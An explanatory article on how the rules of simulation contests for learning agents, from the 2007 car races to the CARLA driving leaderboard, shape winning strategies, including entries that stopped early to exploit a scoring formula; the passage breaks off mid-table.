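# Simulation Contests for Learning Agents: How Their Rules Shape the Strategies That Win

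## What a simulation contest is and which rules it needs

A simulation contest is a competition between programs that act inside a simulator, software that computes step by step how a race track, road, game or market responds to each action. Entrants submit programs they have written or trained, and the organisers run them all under the same conditions and publish a ranking. Researchers have held such contests since at least 2007, when a series of simulated car races began. Many take place alongside academic conferences. The IEEE Conference on Games, for example, lists nine on its *Competitions* page for 2026, including a Pokémon battle simulation, a snake game in which each player sees only the squares around its own head, and a fighting game open only to language models.

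The competing program, called a controller, agent or bot, reads the simulator's state or simulated sensors and chooses the next action. Togelius, Shaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, describe a typical arrangement from their contests on an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. Every 40 milliseconds the controller receives a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario, plus a few other variables, and returns one of 16 actions. A programmer can write such a controller by hand, or its behaviour can come from training or evolution, in which case it is called a learned controller. The person or team who builds a controller is the entrant, and the submitted controller is the entry.

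### From download to ranking

ByteRL, a learned controller, won the last edition of the Strategy Card Game AI Competition in 2022. Kowalski and Miernik ran the contest on a small card game they had designed, as they describe in *Summarizing Strategy Card Game AI Competition* (2023). In the game, two players each build a deck and then fight with it until one player's health reaches zero. In 2022, the simulator generated 120 new cards for every match, and each controller had four seconds to pick up to 30 of them.

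An entrant starts by downloading the referee, the program that contains the rules, deals the cards and updates each controller on the game. Volunteers had also wrapped the game in a standard format for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. ByteRL's makers trained one neural network for both deck-building and battle. Once submitted, the program had to run without their help on a machine with no graphics processor and a memory limit of 256 megabytes.

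The organisers now had to separate skill from luck. They gave every pair of entries the same deals, played each deal ten times because many controllers act partly at random, and repeated each match with the seats swapped. They describe this procedure for the 2019 to 2021 editions. In 2022, ByteRL won 84.4 per cent of its matches, the runner-up won 75 per cent, and a simple baseline supplied by the organisers won 1.3 per cent.

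That percentage is the score, the number that the organisers compute from runs or matches and use for ranking. The field is the set of entries and fixed opponents that a controller meets. In a contest of this kind, the score means little without information about the field. Coac, the first winner, won 94 per cent of its matches in 2019 and 72 per cent in 2021. Its maker had changed only its card preferences between those years, but the opponents were different.

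Organisers often test entries partly on held-out conditions, which are tracks, maps, games or opponents that entrants do not see before the final scoring. The IEEE Conference on Games' *Planet Wars AI Challenge*, for instance, ranks entries on unseen maps so that nobody can fit a controller to particular layouts.

### Three optimisers

A contest winner emerges from three stages of optimisation. First, training increases a reward that the entrant chose. The entrant then adjusts the reward, the network and the settings, and keeps whatever does best on the published score. Finally, the organisers select the highest-scoring entry. Each stage can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for, as a hypothetical example shows.

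Suppose carts must carry parcels through a simulated warehouse for ten minutes. The score is the number of parcels delivered, minus five for every collision the simulator registers. The organisers want carts that are quick and safe.

An untrained cart almost never delivers anything, so one entrant tries to encourage progress by rewarding every metre the cart moves towards its goal. The trained cart rolls back and forth for the full ten minutes. This earns the most reward because the reward adds metres gained without subtracting metres lost. The fault is easy to find because the cart's contest score is zero.

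The entrant repairs the reward, trains two hundred variants and keeps the one that scores best on five practice layouts. The simulator registers a collision only above walking pace, so this variant can lean on the shelves and slide slowly round the corners, which saves time and loses no points. Nobody planned this, but trying two hundred variants against a published scoring rule is likely to reveal any gap in it. An exploit is a strategy like this one, which raises the score within the rules as enforced but defeats the organisers' purpose.

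Now thirty carts enter. Twenty-five of them deliver 40 parcels in every run. The other five learned in training to take a narrow aisle at full speed. They get through in one run in three and deliver 55 parcels; in the rest they crash and deliver 20, for an average below 32. If the organisers run each cart once, there is a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent, chance that at least one of the five gets through, which puts one of them first. If they run each cart thirty times and rank by the average, one of the five has to get through at least 18 times to beat 40. The chance that any of them does so is about 1 per cent.

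However, neither more runs nor held-out layouts catch the sliding cart, because it slides in every run and the gap in the collision check is the same on every layout. Held-out layouts do catch a cart that the entrant has fitted to the five practice layouts. For this reason, *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisers, recommends a development phase with many submissions and a public leaderboard, followed by a final phase in which a single submission is tested on fresh data. It reports that leaderboard overfitting seems to have largely disappeared since organisers adopted this practice. That experience comes mostly from contests on fixed datasets, which have no physics engine to exploit, so it addresses only part of the problem in simulation contests.

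### The rules to fix

Before opening a contest, an organiser has to decide nine things: the task, the information a controller receives, the score, the limits, the opponents, the penalties, the number of runs, what entrants must disclose, and how the rules may change.

A contest's score should fit its task. Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to choose one primary question with one simple metric, and to open a separate track for a second question rather than combine both in a formula. The Mario organisers did this, with one track that scored how far controllers got on 40 levels and another that showed videos of play to about a hundred spectators and asked which players were human. The best controller in the second track convinced 26 per cent of them. The winner of the 2009 gameplay contest always ran and always jumped from the last possible pixel, habits that suited the first track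 but would have revealed it as a program in the second. Most game contests use the game's own score, according to *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020). This saves work, though the game's designers wrote that score to entertain players.

Contests differ in how much information they give controllers. In Halite, an online strategy game described from the designers' perspective in *The Design and Implementation of Modern Online Programming Competitions* (Spector and Truell, 2017), every controller received the complete state of the board on every turn. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) explains that controllers in the Angry Birds contest get only approximate outlines of objects, which a vision module extracts from screenshots. An Angry Birds entry can therefore lose by misjudging where a block ends, as well as by planning badly.

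Limits cover computing time, memory, training data and access to the outside world. Halite's servers isolated each program, capped its processor time and memory, and blocked its network access. Equal limits stop a rich team from winning on hardware alone, but Escalante and colleagues point out that they also prevent some entrants from using their normal tools, and that the winner may then fall short of the state of the art. Organisers must also decide whether to limit how learned controllers are trained before submission. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) proposes that organisers retrain the entries on a fixed budget, because most submitted solutions are specific to one domain, exploit all the computing power their makers have, and are not guaranteed to be reproducible.

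The choice of opponents includes how many meet at once. Halite put between two and six players on a board, and in the final weeks some entrants discovered a non-aggression pact, in which a controller never attacks an opponent that has not attacked it first. Following the pact made almost no difference against ordinary opponents, since little happens in any single turn. But when two or more controllers that followed it shared a board, they left each other alone until few players remained and fought everyone else. Spector and Truell write that this caused much of the volatility in the rankings during the last days. The rules did not mention alliances, and the pact would have been worthless in a two-player game.

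The organiser needs to list the infractions (breaches that the simulator detects and the score penalises, such as a collision) and set a penalty for each. The warehouse contest set a penalty, but its detector worked poorly.

The smaller the difference the organisers want to detect, the more runs they need. Escalante and colleagues give a rule of thumb for classification contests that at least 100/E test examples are needed to know the best entry's error rate E to one significant digit. The same reasoning applies to a controller that either finishes a run or fails. Over N independent runs, the standard error of a small failure rate is about √(E/N), which is E/10 when N = 100/E. A controller that fails one run in ten therefore needs about 1,000 runs to measure its failure rate to within roughly one percentage point, and one that fails one run in a hundred needs 10,000. A simulator makes this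 many runs practical. The Mario software, for example, ran thousands of times faster than the original game.

Organisers disagree about how much entrants should disclose. The StarCraft contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, publishes its entries' source code along with replays and detailed results. Kowalski and Miernik think every contest should require documentation so that later entrants need not start from scratch, and Geometry Friends, a contest on a puzzle game, asks for a report of two to four pages with each submission. The QMUL Game AI Group, at Queen Mary University of London, summarised a discussion at the 2022 IEEE Conference on Games in which organisers suggested making code sharing optional, because some entrants fear that others will steal their code. Having to write a formatted four-page paper can also deter people, so organisers who ask for a write-up should leave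 its contents open. Escalante and colleagues offer a workable compromise, which is to ask little of entrants but make open code a condition of winning a prize.

The same guide advises organisers not to change the rules once the contest has opened, but to reserve the right to do so if the whole result would otherwise be void. Entrants accept an early change more readily than one that wipes out months of work. Organisers have more freedom to change the rules between editions. TPTP's *Competition Organization*, from the organisers of a contest for theorem-proving programs, recommends small changes announced about five months ahead, on the grounds that incremental changes to a contest produce incremental changes in the systems people build for it.

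### Why hold a contest at all

When researchers test a new controller outside a contest, they choose the tracks, the opponents, the number of runs and when to stop tuning. They have also usually put far more effort into the new method than into the older ones they compare it with. In a contest, somebody else makes most of those choices, and every method has someone trying to make it win.

Contests also leave behind shared software. The AI Driving Olympics, a contest for small self-driving robots, gave entrants simulators, driving logs, code templates and working baselines. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) describes how the organisers scored entries in simulation and on standardised hardware.

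By comparing unlike methods, researchers have learned things from contests that they might not have found out from their own tests. The 2009 Mario contest drew 15 entries, several of which were learned controllers. Robin Baumgarten's winning controller searched possible futures with A*, a standard search algorithm, and cleared every level. Togelius and colleagues write that no learned entry came anywhere near the search-based ones. Search also won every edition of the card-game contest up to 2021, but three neural-network controllers took the top places in 2022. A rule change that year had made fixed card lists useless, so the result alone could not show whether learning had improved or the new rules merely suited it. ByteRL's makers settled much of the doubt by training a version for the old rules. It beat the whole 2021 field, with a win rate more than 20 per cent above the runner-up's.

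Togelius (2014) objects in *Game-based AI competitions* that researchers usually look at the game first and then build and tune an AI for it, rather than building an AI and then looking for a game to test it on. The resulting program may be good at nothing else, a problem that independent scoring does not solve.

### When few people enter

A contest with three entries allows little comparison. The 2022 IEEE Conference on Games hosted a record 18 contests, three of which received no entries. *How to Run a Successful Game-Based AI Competition* (Togelius, 2016) examined a number of contests and found that their success varied widely.

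The gameplay track of his own Mario series went from 15 entries in 2009 to nine in 2010, and in 2011 and 2012 it fell below the five that the organisers required for an official result. Entries fell even though researchers kept publishing papers that used the software and teachers set it in dozens of courses. The organisers mostly blame themselves, because they had no reliable system for submissions and records, and people could not tell which version and settings a given event had used. They also say that a video of Baumgarten's controller, which about a million people watched, brought the contest attention but convinced some competitors that they had no chance.

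Halite had more than 1,600 finishers. Its starter packages included a working controller, so a newcomer could appear on the live leaderboard without writing any code. Spector and Truell wanted such a game to take anyone less than ten minutes to understand and set up, to have no simple dominant strategy, and to leave every entrant something to improve. A good starting point can matter even halfway through a contest. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the organisers of a contest on running a power grid offered small prizes to teams that made their entries public, but almost no team did so for two weeks. Then the organisers released a stronger baseline, and submissions rose above 40 a day.

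The speakers at the 2022 discussion also advised announcing a contest a year ahead, so that teachers can build it into their courses, and pointed to a Minecraft settlement contest that took three years to become popular. Prize money attracts entrants faster. Escalante and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle, a commercial contest platform, in which prizes raised participation more than any other factor, but they warn that large prizes also attract people who exploit loopholes and keep quiet about them.

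A large number of entries does not guarantee new ideas, either. The card game drew 2,174 submissions in a month on CodinGame, a site for programming contests, while all its academic editions together drew 22 different controllers. But Kowalski and Miernik found that most of the CodinGame community's work consists of well-known algorithms highly tuned to one game. To fill out the academic editions, they re-entered old controllers automatically. In the first contest of 2020, three new or updated entries competed against eight older ones and two baselines. This worked until a rule change in 2022 left every earlier controller unable to play.

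## One contest from start to finish: simulated car racing, 2007 to 2013

The simulated car races that began in 2007 used a small two-dimensional game in their first year and a realistic racing simulator from 2008 on. After the first contest, the organisers published an account of what had gone wrong, and several later rules match the remedies they suggested. Entrants also described how their controllers worked, so readers can trace particular strategies to particular rules.

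### The waypoint game

Ten teams entered the first contest, and nine of them joined the organisers in writing it up as *The 2007 IEEE CEC simulated car racing competition* (Togelius, Lucas and colleagues, 2008). One or two cars drive on an open field for 500 time steps, or 25 simulated seconds. At each step a controller chooses to drive forwards, backwards or neither, and to steer left, right or straight. The game places three ordered waypoints at random in a square 400 pixels wide. A car scores a point when its centre comes within 30 pixels of the first, known as the current waypoint, but scores nothing for driving over the others. Once a car reaches the current waypoint, the next one becomes current and the game adds a new one to the end of the queue.

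A lone car mainly has to reach the current waypoint quickly. Good drivers slow down in time and arrive already pointing towards the next waypoint. A car that accelerates straight at its current waypoint often ends up circling it without touching it, because the tyres grip less well at speed.

A second car makes the game tactical. If the opponent is certain to reach the current waypoint first, a car that chases it there gains nothing and may also lose the next waypoint, because the opponent will already be heading for it. A car that instead drives directly to the next waypoint and stops on it scores as soon as the opponent takes the current one, because the next waypoint then becomes current. Several of the best controllers spent part of the race stopped for this reason.

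Waiting is also risky, because if the opponent is stuck circling the current waypoint, the parked car could sit there until the race ends. The winning controller stopped waiting after 100 steps, a fifth of the race, and headed for the current waypoint itself. A class of Australian students, whose joint entry came fifth, built a separate module to recognise this kind of stalemate.

### Qualifying against two known drivers

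The organisers first ranked the entries by a qualifying score, the average number of waypoints a car collected over 500 trials in each of three conditions. The car drove alone in one condition and faced a different simple, hand-written driver supplied by the organisers in each of the other two. One always headed for the current waypoint at moderate speed. The other did the same when it was closer to that waypoint than its opponent, and otherwise drove to the next one and stopped there. The four highest-scoring entries then raced each other, and whichever beat the most rivals won.

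Some entries' scores depended heavily on the opponent. Aravind Gowrisankar evolved a neural network that collected 18.1 waypoints alone but only 11.8 against the simpler driver, because it went after the current waypoint regardless of where its opponent was. It collected 14.3 against the more sophisticated driver, probably because that driver gave up waypoints it predicted it would lose.

The qualifying score counted only the waypoints a car collected itself, so a car earned nothing directly by keeping its opponent from scoring. Two cars that collide swap velocities, so a skilful driver could knock an opponent off course and even take some of its speed. Togelius and colleagues list this as the hardest skill in the game. The teams do not mention it in their descriptions of their controllers, and they had little reason to work on it under the qualifying rules.

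Ho Duc Thang and Jonathan Garibaldi of the University of Nottingham came first in qualifying with a score of 20.3. They tuned their controller by hand, without any learning. It planned a path through the current waypoint to the next and steered by fuzzy logic, which uses rules that blend smoothly between cases such as "near" and "far". Tomoharu Nakashima and his students at Osaka Prefecture University came second with 19.5, using two neural networks and some hand-written rules. Chin Hiong Tan scored 19.1 with a controller whose behaviour depended on 11 evolved numbers. Itamar Elhanany and Shay Berant scored 19.0 with a network trained to estimate how many steps the car needed to reach a waypoint. The lowest of the ten entries scored 14.0, and the organisers' simple drivers scored between 9.6 and 11.6.

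The races between the top four looked quite different:

| Match | Average waypoints |
|---|---|
| Ho and Garibaldi v Nakashima | 17.6 to 11.2 |
| Ho and Garibaldi v Tan | 19.2 to 19.1 |
| Ho and Garibaldi v Elhanany and Berant | 18.3 to 17.5 |
| Tan v Nakashima | 18.8 to 13.0 |
| Elhanany and Berant v Nakashima | 18.5 to 13.7 |
| Tan v Elhanany and Berant | 19.4 to 19.4 |

### Why the second-placed entry collapsed

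Nakashima's controller had scored more than Tan's or Elhanany and Berant's in qualifying, yet it lost to each of them by about five waypoints. It probably lost because it chose which waypoint to aim for by running a small simulation of both cars to see which would arrive first. The team knew which drivers it would meet in qualifying and had their source code, so the controller could simulate those drivers accurately.

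The organisers had included a weak and an intermediate opponent so that entrants could not assume too much about how a rival would drive. But there were only two of these programs and both were published, so entrants could model each one individually. Trials against them made up two thirds of the qualifying score.

In the final, the controller no longer had a model of its actual opponent. It modelled every rival as a version of the organisers' more sophisticated driver and adjusted one number, the probability that the modelled rival could move twice in a step, to fit the speed it observed. This accounted only for differences in speed, so the prediction could still be wrong if the rival braked, turned or reversed differently. If the controller wrongly predicted that it would reach the current waypoint first, it arrived too late, and if it wrongly predicted that it would lose, it went to wait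 at the next waypoint and gave up one it could have won.

The scores fit this explanation. None of the three opponents collected unusually many waypoints against Nakashima's car, and Ho and Garibaldi's car had its lowest total in that match. The two cars in a race collected a combined 29 to 32 waypoints when Nakashima's was racing, and 36 to 39 when it was not. Most of the waypoints it missed therefore did not go to its opponent, which suggests that it was often in the wrong place rather than just slower.

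Still, this is an inference. Togelius and colleagues write only that the controller was "presumably" too specialised in beating the qualifying opponents, and they report no test of the idea. One test would be to rerun the matches after giving the controller accurate models of the other finalists. The winning controller also used a simple internal driver to estimate when each car would arrive, so simulating an opponent was not a mistake in itself. Tan's controller used only each car's current speed towards the waypoint and came within a tenth of a waypoint of the winner.

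The order of submission also affected the result. The organisers put each entry online as it arrived, usually with its source code, so that other teams could study it and train against it. In the last few days the leading teams sent in many updates, some designed to beat one another's entries. Ho and Garibaldi submitted theirs on the day of the deadline, so they could study the other entries but nobody had time to respond to theirs. The organisers later suggested adding a second deadline for revisions. Given Ho and Garibaldi's margin over Tan, it is hard to know whether they would have won under that rule.

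### What the organisers wanted to fix

A hand-tuned controller won the first contest, but three entries that relied on learning or evolution were close behind in qualifying, and two of them did almost as well in races against it. The contest therefore did not establish which method of building a controller was best. Togelius and colleagues think that a team's familiarity with its method, the time it spent on tuning and some luck mattered more than which method it chose. They also found two features in most of the better entries and few of the weaker ones: separate modules for separate decisions, and a prediction of which car would reach the current waypoint first.

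Many of the top controllers made these predictions by running simulations inside the simulation, so scoring one entry could take hours on an ordinary laptop, and several entries were arriving every day. The organisers concluded that future contests would need a limit on computing time.

They also worried that they were measuring programming skill more than learning. To address this, they considered changing the tracks or the car between the initial ranking and the final scoring, or giving each controller some time to learn the final version of the problem without its maker present. They doubted whether they could do this simply and without favouring particular learning methods. They also thought a more realistic simulator, such as the open-source car racing game TORCS, might persuade commercial game developers to take part. All four ideas appeared in the rules over the next few years.

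### From full information to sensors

The organisers moved to TORCS for the 2008 contest, described in *The WCCI 2008 simulated car racing competition* (Loiacono, Togelius and colleagues, 2008). TORCS models traction, aerodynamics and fuel consumption on three-dimensional tracks. Its original form was badly suited to a contest because each driver was part of the main program and could read all of its data, including the shape of the whole track, and a slow driver held up everyone else.

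The organisers therefore separated the drivers from the simulator. *Simulated Car Racing Championship Competition Software Manual* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes the resulting system. Each controller runs as a separate program and receives only sensor readings. Nineteen range finders measure the distance to the edge of the track, up to 200 metres away, and 36 more measure the distance to other cars. Other sensors measure values such as the car's speed, damage and distance from the start line. The controller then sets the steering, accelerator, brake, clutch and gear.

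The simulator advances in ticks of 20 simulated milliseconds. At each tick it sends the controller sensor readings and waits 10 milliseconds of real time for an action. If none arrives, it repeats the controller's previous action. A controller that takes 100 milliseconds to respond therefore misses about ten ticks, or 200 milliseconds of simulated time. At 200 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 11 metres in that time with its steering and pedals unchanged, which is harmless on a straight but can easily put it off the road in a bend.

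These rules took away much of what the 2007 strategies relied on. A controller in the waypoint game could copy the whole game engine and try out actions before choosing one, but a TORCS controller has no such copy and little time to use one. It also has to approach bends without knowing what comes after them, because its range finders don't work around corners.

### Why reliability paid in 2008

*Evolving a rule system controller for automatic driving* (Perez, Saez and colleagues, 2008), a paper by one of the five teams that entered, describes the 2008 rules. The organisers used three tracks the entrants had never seen. In the first stage, each car drove alone for 10,000 ticks, or 200 simulated seconds, and the organisers averaged the distance it covered over ten runs. In the second stage, the five entries raced each other ten times and were scored on their finishing order. Both stages used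 Formula 1's points system at the time, which gave 10 points for first place, 8 for second, 6 for third, and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the next five places.

Under these rules a reliable driver could easily beat a faster one. For example, a car that covers 10 kilometres in a good run but crashes out halfway through three runs in ten would average 8.5 kilometres and lose to a car that covers 9 kilometres every time. The points system also favours reliability in the races. In a field of five, a driver that either wins or comes last must win more than two races in three to outscore one that always comes second.

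Perez and colleagues built this into their controller's training. The controller was a small set of rules, each matching a situation, such as "fast, near the edge, bend close ahead", to an action. Since random rules almost never got a car round the track, the team began with a slow driver that stayed in the middle of the road. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly combined and altered the rules, keeping a new one only if it improved the controller's result over three laps. Lap time had a weight of 0.4 in that result, and damage had a weight of 0.6.

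The team gives two reasons for this choice. A controller scored on lap time alone would have learned the bends of the training track and been useless on others. And a badly damaged car would eventually stop and could no longer add to its distance.

Entrants could also train with damage switched off. Loiacono and colleagues recommend this in their manual for very long experiments, because damage carried over from earlier driving makes comparisons noisy and may remove the car altogether. The setting is sensible for measuring speed, but a controller trained this way loses only time when it hits a wall, so the entrant has to add a penalty or test it again with damage on.

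### Practice laps and unreliable sensors

By 2009 the contest had become a championship with rounds at three conferences (Loiacono, Lanzi and Cardamone, *The 2009 Simulated Car Racing Championship*, 2010). By 2011 the organisers had also let controllers practise on the contest track and added noise to their range finders.

*The 2011 Simulated Car Racing Championship @ CIG-2011*, a set of slides by the organisers (Loiacono, Cardamone and colleagues, 2011), describes the procedure for that year's last round. Each controller had an unscored warm-up of 100,000 ticks, about 33 simulated minutes, on each of three tracks that the entrants had not seen. It then drove alone for 10,000 ticks to qualify, and the best eight controllers raced each other. The software signalled the current stage to each controller, so it could explore during the warm-up and drive for points afterwards.

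According to the manual, the random error in each track sensor reading has a standard deviation of 20 metres, or 10 per cent of the sensor's range. For the sensors that detect other cars, it is 4 metres, or 2 per cent. The software leaves this noise off by default, so an entrant who missed that detail could spend months developing a controller for much more accurate sensors than it would have in the contest.

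A controller can reduce the error by averaging successive readings. Their errors are independent, so the average of n readings has an error of about 20/√n metres, or 4 metres for 25 readings. But 25 readings take half a second, and a car at 200 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time, so the average partly describes road the car has already passed. The controller can also point five additional sensors in one direction. These have an error of only 2 metres, but they cover a narrow angle and work once a second.

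Practice helps with this problem because a controller that remembers the track can combine readings from the same place on many laps without reacting late. At the speed of the fastest cars in 2011, a controller could drive about 100 kilometres during the warm-up.

### Maps made from mistakes

The entrants used the warm-up in several ways. AUTOPIA, a controller by a Spanish team, kept a list with one number for every metre of the track, all initially set to 1. Whenever the car left the road or suffered damage, the controller multiplied the numbers for the preceding 250 metres by 0.95. The list served as a map of where to drive more slowly. The reduction covered the preceding 250 metres because a car that runs off in a bend has usually braked too late on the way in.

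Three accidents at the same place bring the number down to 0.95³, or 0.86. A car that takes the bend 14 per cent more slowly needs about 26 per cent less grip, because the sideways force grows with the square of the speed. AUTOPIA also slowed down everywhere by 2 per cent for each 1,000 points of damage.

This simple method needed only the car's damage, whether it was on the road and its distance from the start line. The contest software adds no noise to those readings, so the speed map could be accurate even though the range finders were not, an advantage the slides do not mention. The method's weakness, at least as the slides describe it, was that it never raised a speed after lowering it, so one unlucky spin would permanently slow the car at that point.

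Ready2Win, from the Slovak University of Technology, drove its first lap slowly to find out where each bend started and ended and how sharp it was. On later laps it raised its speed according to how much the car was sliding sideways, and lowered it when the car left the road.

Mr. Racer, from the Technical University of Dortmund, learned a model of the track in the warm-up. It also dealt with sensor noise directly, by smoothing the readings over time and then fitting curves through the points it had detected on each side of the road. A false reading affects a curve fitted through many points less than it affects a controller that steers by individual sensors. Members of the Dortmund team wrote about the noise problem in *TORCS sensor noise removal and multi-objective track selection for driving style adaptation* (Preuss, Quadflieg and Rudolph, 2011).

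It is well documented, then, that teams built track models, speed maps and noise filters for these rules. How much the additions helped is less clear. The results of the last round in 2011 give only a rough idea:

| Entry | Use of the warm-up, as the slides describe it | Qualifying points | Race points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPIA | Speed map | 24 | 32 |
| Mr. Racer | Track model | 21 | 18.5 |
| Powaah | None mentioned | 20 | 17 |
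| Ho Duc Thang | None | 20 | 8 |
| Ready2Win | Track model and speeds | 11 | 16.5 |
| Mariscal and Fernández | None mentioned | 11 | 11 |
| COBOSTAR | None mentioned | 5 | 10 |
| BFB3 | None mentioned | 3 | 10.5 |
| Cardamone | None mentioned | 2 | did not qualify |
| CRABCAR | Track model and tactics for bends | 0 | did not qualify |

Controllers could qualify well without learning the track beforehand, and learning it did not ensure a good result. The top two in qualifying had both learned the track, but the next two apparently had not, and CRABCAR, which had, came last. Ho Duc Thang, the 2007 winner, entered a controller that ignored the warm-up and modelled the track as it drove. It covered more distance than any other controller on one of the three tracks.

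The entries also differed in their steering, braking and tuning, so the table cannot isolate the effect of practice. That would require running the same controller on the same tracks with and without a warm-up, and with and without noise. AUTOPIA's speed map probably made it more reliable, but the slides include no such comparison.

### Points for position, speed and staying intact

The qualifying points rewarded consistency across tracks. AUTOPIA came third, second and first on the three tracks and had the highest points total. Mr. Racer won the first track and came second on the last, but fell to sixth on the middle one, where it covered 878 metres less than Powaah. Under the points system, it lost only three points on that bad run, scoring 3 instead of 6. If the organisers had added up the distances instead, AUTOPIA would still have been first, but Powaah would have moved up to second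 and Mr. Racer dropped to fourth.

For the races, the organisers ran the eight qualifiers eight times on each track, with a random starting grid each time. They used the Formula 1 points again, with two extra points for the fastest lap and two for the least damage. Two points made a big difference in the middle of the field, where a car that finished fifth with the least damage scored 6 points, the same as a car that finished third without a bonus.

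The bonus for least damage gave drivers a reason to avoid contact, but it did not depend on who was at fault. A car that pushed a rival into a wall without being damaged itself lost nothing. Later racing contests have penalised contact more directly.

Loiacono and colleagues note that race results were mostly close to qualifying results and that the start was crucial. The main exception was Ho's controller, which was level with Powaah in qualifying but came last in the races. It could not deal with other cars. This weakness could not show up in qualifying, where each car ran alone, but it probably lost him most of his points in the eight-car races. Ready2Win, which had modules for overtaking and for getting back on the road, rose from joint fifth to fourth.

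Seven teams submitted controllers during the 2011 season, and the organisers added three from earlier championships for comparison. One of these, Luigi Cardamone's evolved neural network, had won a contest in 2008 but came ninth out of ten in the last qualifying session of 2011. The newer controllers may have been better, or a network built for the earlier rules may have performed badly with noise and gained nothing from practice. The organisers' results don't show which explanation is right. AUTOPIA, another of the three older entries, won every round that year and finished with 100 points to Mr. Racer's 61.5.

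## Writing the score: how a formula decides how agents drive

The organisers of a car race can rank entries largely by distance or finishing order. In an urban driving contest, they also have to count collisions and ignored red lights and stop signs, so they need a formula that sets how much progress a collision cancels out. The leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, is a good example because its organisers have published several versions of their formula and entrants have written about how they adapted to it. A second contest, held on the nuPlan simulator in 2023, shows what can happen when organisers add up scores from two kinds of test.

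### Progress multiplied by penalties

A controller in the CARLA contest receives data from simulated cameras and other sensors, along with a list of points on its route that can be hundreds of metres apart. It has to drive the route through traffic and deal with staged situations such as jaywalkers, construction sites and parked cars with open doors. The 20 validation routes that the organisers supplied for version 2.0 average 12.4 kilometres, and each has around 100 staged situations.

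The driving score for a route is the percentage of it that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty that starts at 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* assigns a factor to each type of infraction, and every infraction multiplies the penalty by its factor. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. The organisers rank entries by their average driving score over all routes.

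Each penalty applies to everything the car has earned so far, so a car has nine times as much to lose from a collision after nine kilometres as after one kilometre. It can avoid that risk by standing still, because the simulator ends the route after 180 simulated seconds without any action and the car keeps its score.

### Why stopping early paid

Suppose a car commits infractions at random, at an average rate of λ per kilometre, and each one multiplies its penalty by p. Over a very short distance dx, it has a probability λ·dx of losing a fraction 1 − p of its score. The expected penalty therefore shrinks at a rate of λ(1 − p) per kilometre, and on a route of length L the expected driving score after x kilometres is

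100 × (x/L) × exp(−λ(1 − p)x).

The distance term grows steadily while the exponential term shrinks, and their product peaks at x = 1/(λ(1 − p)).

Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre route hits another vehicle every two kilometres on average, so that λ is 0.5 and p is 0.6. Each further kilometre then puts about 20 per cent of its score at risk. After two kilometres, driving one more increases the distance covered by 50 per cent, which is well worth the risk. After five kilometres, one more increases it by only 20 per cent, and the gain and the expected loss balance. A car that stops there has an expected score of 18.4, compared with 13.5 for a car that finishes. The infraction rates in this example and the others below for a 10-kilometre route are invented and don't describe any real entry.

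The best stopping point depends on how well the car drives, not on the length of the route. If a car hits something once every 10 kilometres, its score peaks at 25 kilometres, so on this route it should finish. Version 2.0 therefore gave weak drivers a reason to stop early, and nearly all the learned controllers were weak on these routes.

### What the entrants did

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated how their own entry's driving score depends on how much of the route it completes. The entry came second in the 2024 contest among controllers using only sensors and first among those that also had a map. They combined all infractions into one coefficient, I, the factor by which the penalty is multiplied over an average kilometre. After a fraction x of a route L kilometres long, the driving score is roughly 100·x·I^(xL),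 which peaks at x = −1/(L ln I).

For routes averaging 10.3 kilometres, stopping pays whenever I is below 0.907. A car gets there by hitting about two other vehicles per route. The team estimated an I of 0.43 for their own controller, which put its best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres. Since this was only an estimate, they set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. (Their formula favours slightly earlier stops than the one above because it uses the average number of infractions and ignores lucky runs. In the 10-kilometre example, it would recommend stopping at 3.9 kilometres instead of five.)

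The team also found that stopping early more than tripled their controller's score on the validation routes, from 1.08 to 3.73, even though its average route completion fell from 50.2 per cent to 10.9 per cent. These routes were in a town they had kept out of the training data.

The organisers multiply completion by penalty for each route and then average the results. A car with an average route completion of 50.2% and an average penalty of 0.10 can therefore score only 1.08, even though multiplying those two averages gives about 5. The routes on which a car drives furthest are usually also the ones on which it collects the most infractions, so its good completion figures are rarely multiplied by its good penalty figures.

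The winner among the sensor-only entries stopped early too. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, report that it beat the best competing submission by 32.6 per cent. In a later paper, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, give official scores for four stopping thresholds, apparently in metres:

| Stopping threshold | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 | 3.93 |
| 1,800 | 4.49 |
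| 2,100 | 6.87 |
| 2,400 | 6.35 |

Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the scores of identical controllers could differ by more than one point between submissions, so the last two results may differ by chance. The rise from 3.93 to 6.87 is harder to attribute to chance, and it is larger than the gap between the winner's 6.9 and the 5.6 that Zimmerlin and colleagues report for their own best version. The choice of when to stop may therefore have affected the ranking as much as how well the agents drove.

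Secret test routes did not prevent this, because the formula was the same on every route and entrants could use the score from each submission to adjust the stopping distance. None of the good entries completed more than about 18 per cent of the distance, so Zimmerlin and colleagues also infer that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". That is less certain, since a car can also cover little distance because it gets stuck.

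### The repair in version 2.1

In March 2025 the organisers replaced the penalty. According to CARLA, entrants had started looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving, which went against the spirit of the contest. The routes and staged situations stayed the same, but the organisers advise against comparing scores between the two versions.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the new penalty as

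P = 1/(1 + Σ c·n),

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient for that type. The organisers chose coefficients that leave the cost of a first infraction almost unchanged. The difference appears when infractions accumulate:

| Infraction | Version 2.0 factor | Version 2.1 coefficient | Penalty after one, 2.0 / 2.1 | Penalty after five, 2.0 / 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
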